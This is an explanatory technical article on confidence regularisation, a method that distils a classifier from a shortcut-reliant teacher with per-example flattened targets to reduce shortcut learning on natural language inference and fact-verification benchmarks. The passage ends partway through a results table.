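# Confidence regularisation by distillation from a biased teacher

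## Shortcuts, confidence and distillation

Confidence regularisation trains a text classifier to rely less on shortcuts. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. If most of the sentences containing "never" in a dataset have the same label, a classifier can learn to predict that label from "never" and ignore the rest of the sentence. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) proposed the method and tested it on BERT, a 2018 language model whose base version has about 110 million parameters. Most of the experiments that followed, up to 2023, also used models of roughly that size.

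The method trains the same classifier twice. The first copy is the teacher. It trains on the data in the ordinary way and so picks up the shortcut, which is why Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, call it a "biased teacher". The second copy, the student, trains on the probabilities that the teacher predicts. Before that step a formula flattens those probabilities, strongly where a shortcut alone would solve the example and hardly at all where it would not. Only the student goes into use. (Most papers on the subject write "bias" for a shortcut, whether or not it has anything to do with social prejudice.)

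### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies (or "entails") another, the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise does not imply it, because the actor paid the doctor. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words will get this pair wrong. It will get "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" right, and its accuracy on pairs like that does not show that it ignored the word order.

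Ordinary training does little to remove the word-overlap rule. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 shortcut-supporting training pairs, for which word overlap gives the correct label, and only 261 pairs for which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" for that pattern and keep the overlap rule everywhere else.

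McCoy and colleagues then tested four models of the time, including BERT, on sentence pairs with complete word overlap. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not, most of their scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 39% on one type of pair ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor") and 0% on pairs that simply swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to the training data rather than the model, because BERT had done well on an earlier test of subject-verb agreement that requires telling a subject from an object. This matters because new training targets can only help if the model is able to represent the distinction.

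Some shortcuts use only half of the input. To build MNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. A quick way to write a contradiction is to add a negation, and many workers did so. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled about 53% of MNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels from the hypotheses alone in inference data written by large language models.

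### The training sets and their challenge sets

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The shortcut works on this data too, so a model can score well whether or not it depends on the shortcut. Researchers therefore also test models on a challenge set, where following the shortcut often gives the wrong answer. The experiments on confidence regularisation mostly use three training sets and four challenge sets.

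MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, each labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two challenge sets are used with it, HANS and MNLI-hard. HANS, from McCoy and colleagues, is designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails. Its 30,000 pairs are generated from templates, every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, and in half of the pairs the premise does not imply the hypothesis. MNLI-hard is designed so that the hypothesis-only shortcut fails, and keeps only the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong. They note that it still contains shortcuts. Once the contradictions with "no" are removed, the word occurs mostly in pairs with the other two labels and becomes a clue for those.

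FEVER is a fact-checking dataset with about 243,000 training examples. Each pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia and is labelled by whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide. The shortcut is to predict the label from the wording of the claim alone. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced FEVER-Symmetric, which rearranges claims and evidence so that predicting from the claim alone is no better than guessing at random. Each of its two versions has only 712 examples, so a gap of one or two points between methods is about 7 to 14 examples.

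The third training set is QQP, which contains question pairs from Quora labelled "duplicate" or "non-duplicate". Questions that share most of their words are usually duplicates, so a model can classify many pairs correctly from word overlap alone. This shortcut fails on PAWS, where the questions in each pair share almost all their words but most pairs are not duplicates. An invented example is "Is the bus faster than the train?" and "Is the train faster than the bus?"

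### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score $z_i$ for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The model predicts entailment, and its confidence is the probability it gives to that label, here 0.94.

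Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: in a calibrated model, 80 of them should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the predictions into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with more weight on the larger groups:

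$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of predictions. The following table has invented figures for 100 of them.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
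| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10, which papers often multiply by 100 and report as 10.0. Lower is better. Most of the error here comes from the top group, where the model is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time. The formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so a model that is too cautious also scores badly. ECE also depends on the dataset, so a model with a low ECE on ordinary MNLI pairs can still be severely overconfident on HANS.

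Neural networks tend to be overconfident, partly because of the standard training loss. For each example, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by raising its confidence. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts an example's loss from about 0.105 to 0.010. Their evidence comes from 2017 networks and does not hold for every later design. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer image models were both accurate and well calibrated.

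In text classifiers, though, the link between shortcuts and overconfidence seems well supported. Du and colleagues found that BERT-type models pick up shortcut features very early in training and give overconfident predictions on inputs where those features are strong. Confidence regularisation builds on this finding by using training to directly lower the excess confidence on examples that support the shortcut.

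### Distillation and label smoothing

Distillation can be used to lower a model's confidence. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) originally developed it, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, to compress a large model, or several, into a small one. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Normal training gives a model one correct label per example, while distillation gives the student a soft target, which is the teacher's probability for every label.

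The probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a model may assign only a tiny probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. A student trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, information that a bare label doesn't contain.

A confident teacher gives the unlikely labels probabilities so small that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before they apply the softmax. At $T = 4$, the scores 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give about 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. The labels stay in the same order, but the distribution is much flatter. The student trains at the same temperature and uses $T = 1$ after training.

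Soft targets can carry a surprising amount of information. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. Once they corrected one constant in its output layer, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the soft targets for other digits assigned to "3". Soft targets pass on a teacher's behaviour in general, which can include shortcuts. A teacher that relies on word overlap will give its student near-certain "entailment" targets for overlapping pairs unless something flattens them first.

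Confidence regularisation uses self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher rather than a smaller one. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found that such students outperform their teachers on image classification and language modelling. They also asked why, a question that returns in research on shortcuts. The benefit might come from what the soft targets reveal about the wrong labels, or from a hidden weighting of examples, because an example on which the teacher is unsure pulls the student less strongly towards the correct label.

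Uniform label smoothing softens the targets without a teacher. It takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels, leaving the correct label with $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and every other label with $\alpha/K$. With three labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the others, for every example. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed that this reduces overconfidence. The ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.024 for an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and from 0.071 to 0.035 for another on ImageNet.

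The same paper found that label smoothing can make a teacher worse for distillation. Smoothing erases much of the information in the teacher's probabilities for the wrong labels, so the student learns less from them. On MNIST, a teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate (0.91% against 0.74%).

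Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, interpret self-distillation as label smoothing whose strength varies by example, with the teacher setting the amount. They trained students on CIFAR-100 from a single teacher at various temperatures. The average uncertainty in the targets kept rising with the temperature, but the students' accuracy stopped improving at about $T = 2.5$, which is also about where the targets stopped becoming more varied from example to example. This is a correlation from one set-up, but it suggests that smoothing every target by the same amount misses part of the benefit. Confidence regularisation also varies the smoothing by example, but the amount depends on how well a shortcut solves the example as well as on the teacher's prediction.

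### Rival methods that discount easy examples

Other methods for weakening a known shortcut already existed when Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularisation. Like confidence regularisation, they start by training a bias-only model, a weak model that can use little beyond the shortcut. For word overlap, its input might be only how many of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, and for FEVER, only the claim. If this model gives a high probability to an example's correct label, the shortcut probably gives the right answer on that example. Confidence regularisation uses that probability as the shortcut weight, β, which controls how much it flattens the teacher's output. The other methods use it to reduce how much the main model can learn from the example.

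The simplest of them is example reweighting. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, multiply the loss on each example by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the example gets a tenth of its normal weight. The method needs some examples that go against the shortcut, so that it can give them more weight than the rest. In one of their artificial datasets, the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal, and the method performed poorly.

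Product of experts trains the main model together with the bias-only model, whose parameters stay fixed. For each label, it multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales the results to add up to 1, and computes the loss on this combined prediction. Suppose the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, while the main model has learned nothing and gives each of the three labels 1/3. The combined probability of the correct label is still 0.9, and the loss is about 0.11. If the main model were trained alone, its loss would be about 1.10, and it would learn much more from this example. Only the main model is used after training.

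This multiplication assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut is unrelated to everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that violates this assumption. A token at the start of the hypothesis usually indicated the label, and another at the end showed whether the opening token was reliable. When it was unreliable, an unbiased model would have assigned the indicated label a probability of about 33%, but the product-of-experts model assigned it 22.5%. That model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution in advance, so it treated the opening token as evidence against the label when it should have ignored the token.

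Clark and colleagues' remedy is learned-mixin, in which the main model also learns how much influence the bias-only model should have on each example. It gave 34.5% on the same test. However, the main model can set that influence to zero and learn the shortcut itself. They added a penalty to discourage this, but had no suitable development data, so they chose the penalty's strength using the test set, which they acknowledge as an important caveat.

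All of these methods tend to lose in-distribution accuracy. Utama and colleagues attribute the loss to the discounted examples, which contribute so little to training that the training set is in effect smaller. Discounting them can lose useful information. When a premise mentions "dogs" and the hypothesis mentions "animals", the label may be easy to guess from the hypothesis, as Gururangan and colleagues note, but the pair also teaches the model that a dog is an animal. The FEVER results in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) fit this explanation. Product of experts lowered BERT's in-distribution accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0%, and adding the ordinary loss on the correct labels brought it back to 85.3%. With that addition, the score on FEVER-Symmetric fell from 60.0% to 57.9%, a difference within the spread between training runs.

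## How the softened targets are made and why they weaken a shortcut

Confidence regularisation changes an example's target, whereas the rival methods reduce the example's contribution to training. The student trains on every example but learns to make less confident predictions on those that a shortcut can solve.

### The three models

Utama and colleagues built a different bias-only model for each shortcut. For word overlap, it is a small classifier with a few hand-made inputs: whether every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, what fraction of hypothesis words occur in the premise, and how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. For the other shortcuts, the model takes only the hypothesis (MNLI) or only the claim (FEVER) as input. The method uses only the probability β that the bias-only model assigns to the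 correct label of each training example.

β is different from the bias-only model's confidence. Take a pair with complete word overlap whose correct label is neutral. The bias-only model might give 0.90 to entailment, 0.06 to neutral and 0.04 to contradiction. It is very confident, but β is only 0.06, because the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. If the correct label were entailment, the same output would give a β of 0.90.

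The teacher is a full BERT model that reads both sentences. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) specifies that it trains with the standard loss on the correct labels. Du and colleagues call it the "biased teacher", which is easy to confuse with the "biased model", many papers' name for the bias-only model. Both models follow the shortcut, but the teacher can also do much of the task, while the bias-only model can do little else.

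The student takes the same input as any other classifier and does not need β, which nobody could compute for a new example because it depends on the correct label. Running the student takes no more compute than running an ordinary BERT, but training takes at least twice as much. Liu and colleagues also trained with confidence regularisation for five passes over MNLI, compared with three for ordinary training.

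### From probabilities to soft targets

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the bias-only model and record β for every training example.
2. Train the teacher on the full inputs and record the probability $p_j$ that it gives to each label $j$ of every training example.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities for each example, using that example's β.
4. Train the student on the flattened probabilities and discard the other two models.

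The formula for the third step is

$$S(p,\beta)_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Raising probabilities to a power below 1 brings them closer together, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1 again. If β is 0, the power is 1 and nothing changes. If β is 1, the power is 0 and every label gets the same probability. The student, whose own probabilities are $q_j$, then minimises the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

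$$L = -\sum_j S(p,\beta)_j \log q_j$$

The correct label does not appear in this loss. It affects the student only through β and through what the teacher learned from it.

Suppose the teacher gives 0.95 to entailment, 0.04 to neutral and 0.01 to contradiction. The table shows the student's target at several values of β. Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| β | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
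|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When β is below 1, the softened targets rank the labels in the same order as the teacher. The flattening is mild at low β and becomes much stronger as β approaches 1. It also depends on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.999, 0.0008 and 0.0002, a β of 0.8 lowers the top probability only to 0.70. This is a weakness because teachers tend to be most overconfident on the examples where the shortcut is strong.

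Utama and colleagues compute the targets once, before the student starts training. They point out that the method has no hyperparameters to tune, which helps when a challenge set has no development data. But someone still has to design the bias-only model, and its design affects every target.

### A separate temperature for each example

The flattening formula is the temperature from ordinary distillation in another form. If the teacher's raw scores are $v_j$, its probabilities are $p_j = e^{v_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. Putting this into the formula gives

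$$S(p,\beta)_j = \frac{(e^{v_j}/Z)^{1-\beta}}{\sum_k (e^{v_k}/Z)^{1-\beta}} = \frac{e^{(1-\beta)v_j}}{\sum_k e^{(1-\beta)v_k}}$$

because $Z^{1-\beta}$ occurs in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The result is a softmax of the raw scores multiplied by $1-\beta$, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of

$$T = \frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, prove this equivalence for powers in general. A β of 0.2 corresponds to a temperature of 1.25, 0.8 to 5, and 0.95 to 20.

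Flattening multiplies the log-odds between any two labels (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by $1-\beta$. In the example above, the teacher's log-odds of entailment against neutral are log(0.95/0.04), or about 3.17. At β = 0.8, they shrink to a fifth of that, about 0.63.

In confidence regularisation, the student trains at a temperature of 1, rather than at the teacher's temperature as in the distillation that Hinton and colleagues describe. If the student's scores were also divided by 5 during training and it matched the target of 0.52, 0.27 and 0.21 perfectly, it would give 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 once back at a temperature of 1. These are the teacher's original probabilities, so the flattening would have no effect and the method would not work.

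Zheng and Yang observed something similar in image classifiers, where distillation with a temperature of 4 for both teacher and student made the students more confident than ordinary training did. They also report that students generalise better when temperature is applied only to the teacher. *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) derives the softmax from information theory and concludes that temperatures can differ between teacher and student and from one example to the next.

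In later work on general distillation, *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (Aizawa and Hayashi, 2026) also varies the teacher's temperature by example, but keeps adjusting it during training to reduce the mismatch between teacher and student. An example on which the two already agree can then get a sharper target. Under confidence regularisation, a word-overlap pair that both models confidently call entailment would still get a very soft target if its β were high, since their agreement may just mean that both use the shortcut.

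### How the target changes what the student learns

The gradient of the loss shows how a target changes the student. If $z_i$ are the student's raw scores, then $\log q_j = z_j - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of $\log q_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $1-q_i$ when $i=j$ and $-q_i$ otherwise. Since the targets add up to 1,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = -S_i + q_i\sum_j S_j = q_i - S_i$$

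Training moves against the gradient, so the push on each score is $S_i - q_i$. This is positive when the student gives the label less probability than the target does, negative when it gives more, and zero when the two probabilities are equal.

With a hard label, the target for the correct label is 1, so the push on its score is $1-q$, which is never negative. Example reweighting multiplies that push by $1-\beta$. In product of experts, the push is 1 minus the probability that the student and the bias-only model jointly give to the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) point out in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* that this push vanishes when the joint prediction is certain and correct, and equals $1-q$ when the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

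The table below compares the methods on one example that supports the shortcut. β is 0.8, the bias-only model gives 0.1 to each wrong label, and the teacher gives the probabilities used above. The entries show the push on the correct label's score for a student that has learned nothing yet and for one that is already 95% confident.

| Method | Student gives 1/3 | Student gives 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
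| Hard label | +0.667 | +0.050 |
| Example reweighting | +0.133 | +0.010 |
| Product of experts | +0.200 | +0.007 |
| Softened target | +0.184 | −0.433 |

Of the four methods, only the softened target pushes the confident student's prediction back down. Under the other three, more confidence on this example always lowers the loss, even if only slightly. With the softened target, the loss rises once the student gives the correct label a probability above 0.52, so training weakens whatever made the student so confident, including the shortcut. Uniform label smoothing has the same effect, but the push would be much weaker here, at −0.017 with $\alpha = 0.1$.

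For the untrained student, in the left-hand column, the softened target gives a slightly weaker push than product of experts, 0.184 compared with 0.200. This fits the usual account of the method less well. Utama and colleagues argue that confidence regularisation preserves in-distribution accuracy because the student still has enough incentive to learn from every example, while product of experts takes that incentive away. Their follow-up paper, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), even describes all three methods as ways of down-weighting examples that support the shortcut.

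Product of experts and softened targets differ more clearly when the shortcut is very strong and the student gets the example wrong. Suppose β is 0.95, the bias-only model gives 0.025 to each wrong label, and the student gives 0.2 to the correct label and 0.4 to each of the others. In product of experts, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.90, so the push is only 0.095. With softened targets, the target for the correct label is 0.38, so the push is 0.177. Product of experts can reach a low loss while the student itself still gets the example wrong, because the bias-only model raises the combined probability of the correct label. The softened loss is lowest when the student ranks the labels as the teacher does.

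A check by Utama and colleagues fits this explanation. They found that much of the accuracy a product-of-experts model lost on MNLI when trained against word overlap came from examples that the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only model back after training restored accuracy on MNLI, but accuracy on HANS fell back to its original poor level.

### An illustration with 100 examples

A single example cannot show how much the shortcut helps over a whole dataset, because that also depends on the examples where it fails. In an invented training set, 100 question pairs have almost complete word overlap. Ninety are duplicates, which support the shortcut, and ten are non-duplicates, which contradict it.

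A student that can see only the overlap has to give all 100 pairs the same probability of being duplicates, and its loss is lowest when that probability equals the average target. With hard labels the average is 0.90. The log-odds of "duplicate" are then log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20, which measures how strongly ordinary training rewards the shortcut on its own.

Suppose the bias-only model has also learned to give 0.90 to "duplicate" on every pair. Then β is 0.90 for the ninety duplicates and 0.10 for the ten others. Suppose also that the teacher has learned to tell the two groups apart and gives the correct label 0.95 every time. After flattening, the target for "duplicate" is about 0.573 on the ninety pairs and 0.066 on the ten. The average is

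$$\frac{90 \times 0.573 + 10 \times 0.066}{100} \approx 0.522$$

and the log-odds are about 0.09. The table adds what happens without flattening and when the teacher makes mistakes on the ten non-duplicates, giving 0.95 to the wrong label.

| Training targets | Average target for "duplicate" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.900 | 2.20 |
| Teacher's probabilities without flattening | 0.860 | 1.82 |
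| Flattened, teacher always right | 0.522 | 0.09 |
| Flattened, teacher wrong on 5 of the 10 | 0.566 | 0.26 |
| Flattened, teacher wrong on all 10 | 0.609 | 0.44 |

In this case, distillation without flattening leaves most of the shortcut's value intact, while flattening removes at least four fifths of it. (Utama and colleagues tested the two parts separately on real data.)

The same change appears in the loss. With hard labels, a student that starts at 50% and learns only the shortcut lowers its average loss from 0.693 to 0.325. That is more than half of the reduction from classifying every pair correctly, which would bring the loss to 0. With flattened targets and an accurate teacher, learning only the shortcut lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.692. Telling the two groups apart lowers it to 0.638, a reduction more than 50 times as large. Both reductions are smaller than with hard labels,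 but the one from the shortcut shrinks far more than the one from the features that identify the exceptions.

Weakening the shortcut can change the student's answers as well as its confidence. Suppose the student has also learned to use word order, which contributes −1.0 to the log-odds of "duplicate" on a new pair. If the contributions add up, the student answers "duplicate" when the shortcut contributes 2.20 and "non-duplicate" when it contributes 0.09.

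The rival methods do even better in this case. Example reweighting gives the ninety duplicates a total weight of 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the ten others a total of 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the two groups balance and the log-odds are 0. In product of experts, the bias-only model already supplies the full log-odds of 2.20, so the student does best by adding 0 from the overlap. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect softened targets to remove a known shortcut more thoroughly than the rivals do, but they may reduce ordinary accuracy less.

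### Weak points in the argument

The formula also flattens the targets for examples without a shortcut. If the bias-only model gives each label of a three-label example a probability of 1/3, β is 1/3 and the temperature is 1.5. The teacher's 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 then become 0.86, 0.10 and 0.04. With two labels, an even split gives a β of 0.5, and a teacher's 0.95 falls to 0.81. Product of experts reduces to ordinary training when the bias-only model's probabilities are even, but confidence regularisation does not. Its targets stay almost unchanged only where the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability near zero.

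A teacher that relies on the shortcut is especially likely to get wrong the examples that go against it. Suppose the correct label of an overlapping pair is neutral, β is 0.05, and the teacher gives 0.80 to entailment, 0.15 to neutral and 0.05 to contradiction. The student's targets are then 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06. These train the student to give the shortcut's answer, entailment, on an example that would have taught it the opposite under ordinary training. In the illustration above, such mistakes raised the log-odds from 0.09 to as much as 0.44.

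How often this happens depends on how well the teacher fits its own training data. The teacher was trained on the correct labels of these pairs and may have memorised some of them, in which case its targets would be right even if it had not learned to use word order. Adding the correct labels to the student's loss would also limit the harm from wrong targets. Hinton and colleagues found that this improved ordinary distillation, and Du and colleagues do it in their version of confidence regularisation.

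β also says nothing about how the teacher reached its answer. A teacher may compare the two sentences correctly on a pair that the shortcut happens to solve as well. The method flattens its output just as strongly as if the teacher had used only the shortcut, so the student gets a weaker signal from correct reasoning too.

A more basic problem is that a student can become less confident without learning a better feature. It could still predict entailment from word overlap, but with a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.95. Its accuracy on HANS would not change, because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. The lower confidence helps only if the student has learned another feature that can now outweigh the shortcut. Softer targets cannot teach that feature if the training data has too few examples that require it.

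The targets even reward the student for continuing to detect the shortcut. If the teacher gives 0.95 to entailment on two pairs, one with a β of 0.8 and the other with a β of 0.2, their targets for entailment are 0.52 and 0.90. To match both, the student has to recognise which pair contains the shortcut and lower its confidence there. A model trained this way could therefore rely less on the shortcut for its answers while still encoding a good deal of information about it. Du and colleagues found that their student still gave high attention to shortcut words on some examples.

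Research on other kinds of distillation is another reason to be cautious about matching outputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) added artificial shortcuts to the images used for distillation. Students trained with simple distillation methods fell to nearly random accuracy on test images, while those trained with a more advanced method, SubDistill, stayed accurate. The paper concludes that the student needs to match the teacher's overall way of reaching a prediction as well as the prediction itself, whereas confidence regularisation matches only the output. However, the experiment covered only images, and none of the methods tested was designed to counter shortcuts.

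In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) also studied text, distilling models trained with several methods against shortcuts, though not with confidence regularisation. The students generally did worse than their teachers on challenge sets. Compared with training the same models without a teacher, distillation improved in-distribution accuracy but on average changed challenge-set accuracy on text by no more than about one point. The researchers suspect that matching a teacher's outputs can pass on its remaining shortcuts. They also found that robustness carried over best between models of similar size. This is encouraging for self-distillation, but their students did not train on targets flattened according to β.

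## The first test, on natural language inference and fact verification

Utama and colleagues first tested confidence regularisation in 2020, with BERT-base as both teacher and student. On HANS, the students scored 8 points higher than ordinary BERT without losing any accuracy on MNLI. The gains on MNLI-hard and FEVER-Symmetric were smaller, and the rival methods often did better there. In a third experiment, on QQP, every method lost some in-distribution accuracy.

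### The set-up

MNLI has two known shortcuts, so Utama and colleagues trained two separate students on it. One student's bias-only model used hand-made word-overlap features. The other's was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, and it received only the hypothesis. The bias-only model for FEVER is cruder and ignores word order, because it merges the vectors of all the words in the claim into one before classifying it.

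Each student was tested only on the challenge set for its own shortcut, so the results can't show whether a student trained to rely less on word overlap also came to rely less, or perhaps more, on the hypothesis alone.

Product of experts and learned-mixin used the same BERT model and the same bias-only models. The comparison is a little unfair to learned-mixin because Utama and colleagues could not tune the strength of its penalty and kept the default value, while product of experts and confidence regularisation have nothing to tune.

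HANS scores can differ a lot between training runs of the same model, so Utama and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report the average and standard deviation. MNLI's official test set allows only a limited number of submissions, so for each method they submitted only the model with the median challenge-set score.

### Results against word overlap

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. The last three columns split HANS by type of pair.

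| Method | MNLI development | HANS | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 72.4 | 52.7 | 57.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0 ± 0.2 | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 77.5 | 54.1 | 63.2 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 69.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 67.2 |

Confidence regularisation and product of experts score about the same on HANS, but product of experts loses 1.5 points on MNLI. Its HANS scores also vary about twice as much between runs. The MNLI column covers "matched" pairs, which come from the same kinds of text as the training data. The result is similar on "mismatched" pairs, which come from other kinds of text. On these, ordinary BERT scores 84.7%, confidence regularisation 84.8% and product of experts 83.1%.

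Utama and colleagues report a 7-point gain on HANS in their abstract, but their table shows a gain of 8.0 points (69.1 minus 61.1). Their discussion also gives the gain for product of experts as 7 points, while the table shows 8.1. The table is the better guide because it has the actual scores.

Almost all of the gain comes from the subsequence and constituent pairs, rather than the lexical-overlap pairs, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. In subsequence pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"), and accuracy rose by 13.8 points. In constituent pairs, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"), and accuracy rose by 9.3 points. Ordinary BERT scored close to 50% on both types, which is what it would get by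 always answering "entailment".

Utama and colleagues also examined one model per method on only the subsequence pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis. Ordinary BERT got 5.6% of these right, product of experts 36.0% and confidence regularisation 43.0%. Both methods did much better than BERT but still worse than guessing. If these models were typical, the overall subsequence scores imply that accuracy on the true entailments fell from nearly 100% to about 90%. The student now answers "entailment" less often when words overlap, sometimes even when "entailment" is correct.

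### Results against the hypothesis-only shortcut

| Method | MNLI development | MNLI-hard, matched | MNLI-hard, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Product of experts | 83.5 ± 0.4 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6 ± 0.2 | 78.3 | 77.3 |

Here confidence regularisation gains about 1.5 points on the challenge set, half as much as product of experts and the least of the three methods. Learned-mixin gains more but loses almost 4 points on ordinary MNLI data. The MNLI-hard scores have no standard deviations, presumably because each comes from a single submitted model.

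The same submissions give a rough idea of what happened on the easier test pairs. MNLI-hard contains about 47% of the test pairs, and the other 53% are those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right. Averaged over matched and mismatched pairs, ordinary BERT scored 83.95% on the full test set and 76.35% on MNLI-hard, so its accuracy on the easier pairs must have been about

$$\frac{83.95 - 0.47 \times 76.35}{0.53} \approx 90.7$$

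The same calculation gives 89.8% for confidence regularisation, 87.2% for product of experts and 81.1% for learned-mixin. All three methods seem to lose some accuracy on pairs that the shortcut solves and gain some on pairs that it doesn't. Confidence regularisation lost about 1 point and gained 1.5, while product of experts lost 3.5 and gained 3. These are only estimates, since there was one model per method, but they suggest that the softened targets produced both the smallest loss and the smallest gain on this shortcut.

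### Results on fact verification

For FEVER, Utama and colleagues added the example-reweighting method from the paper that introduced FEVER-Symmetric. The method's weights depend on how strongly the word pairs in a claim are associated with each label, and it uses no bias-only model.

| Method | FEVER development | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
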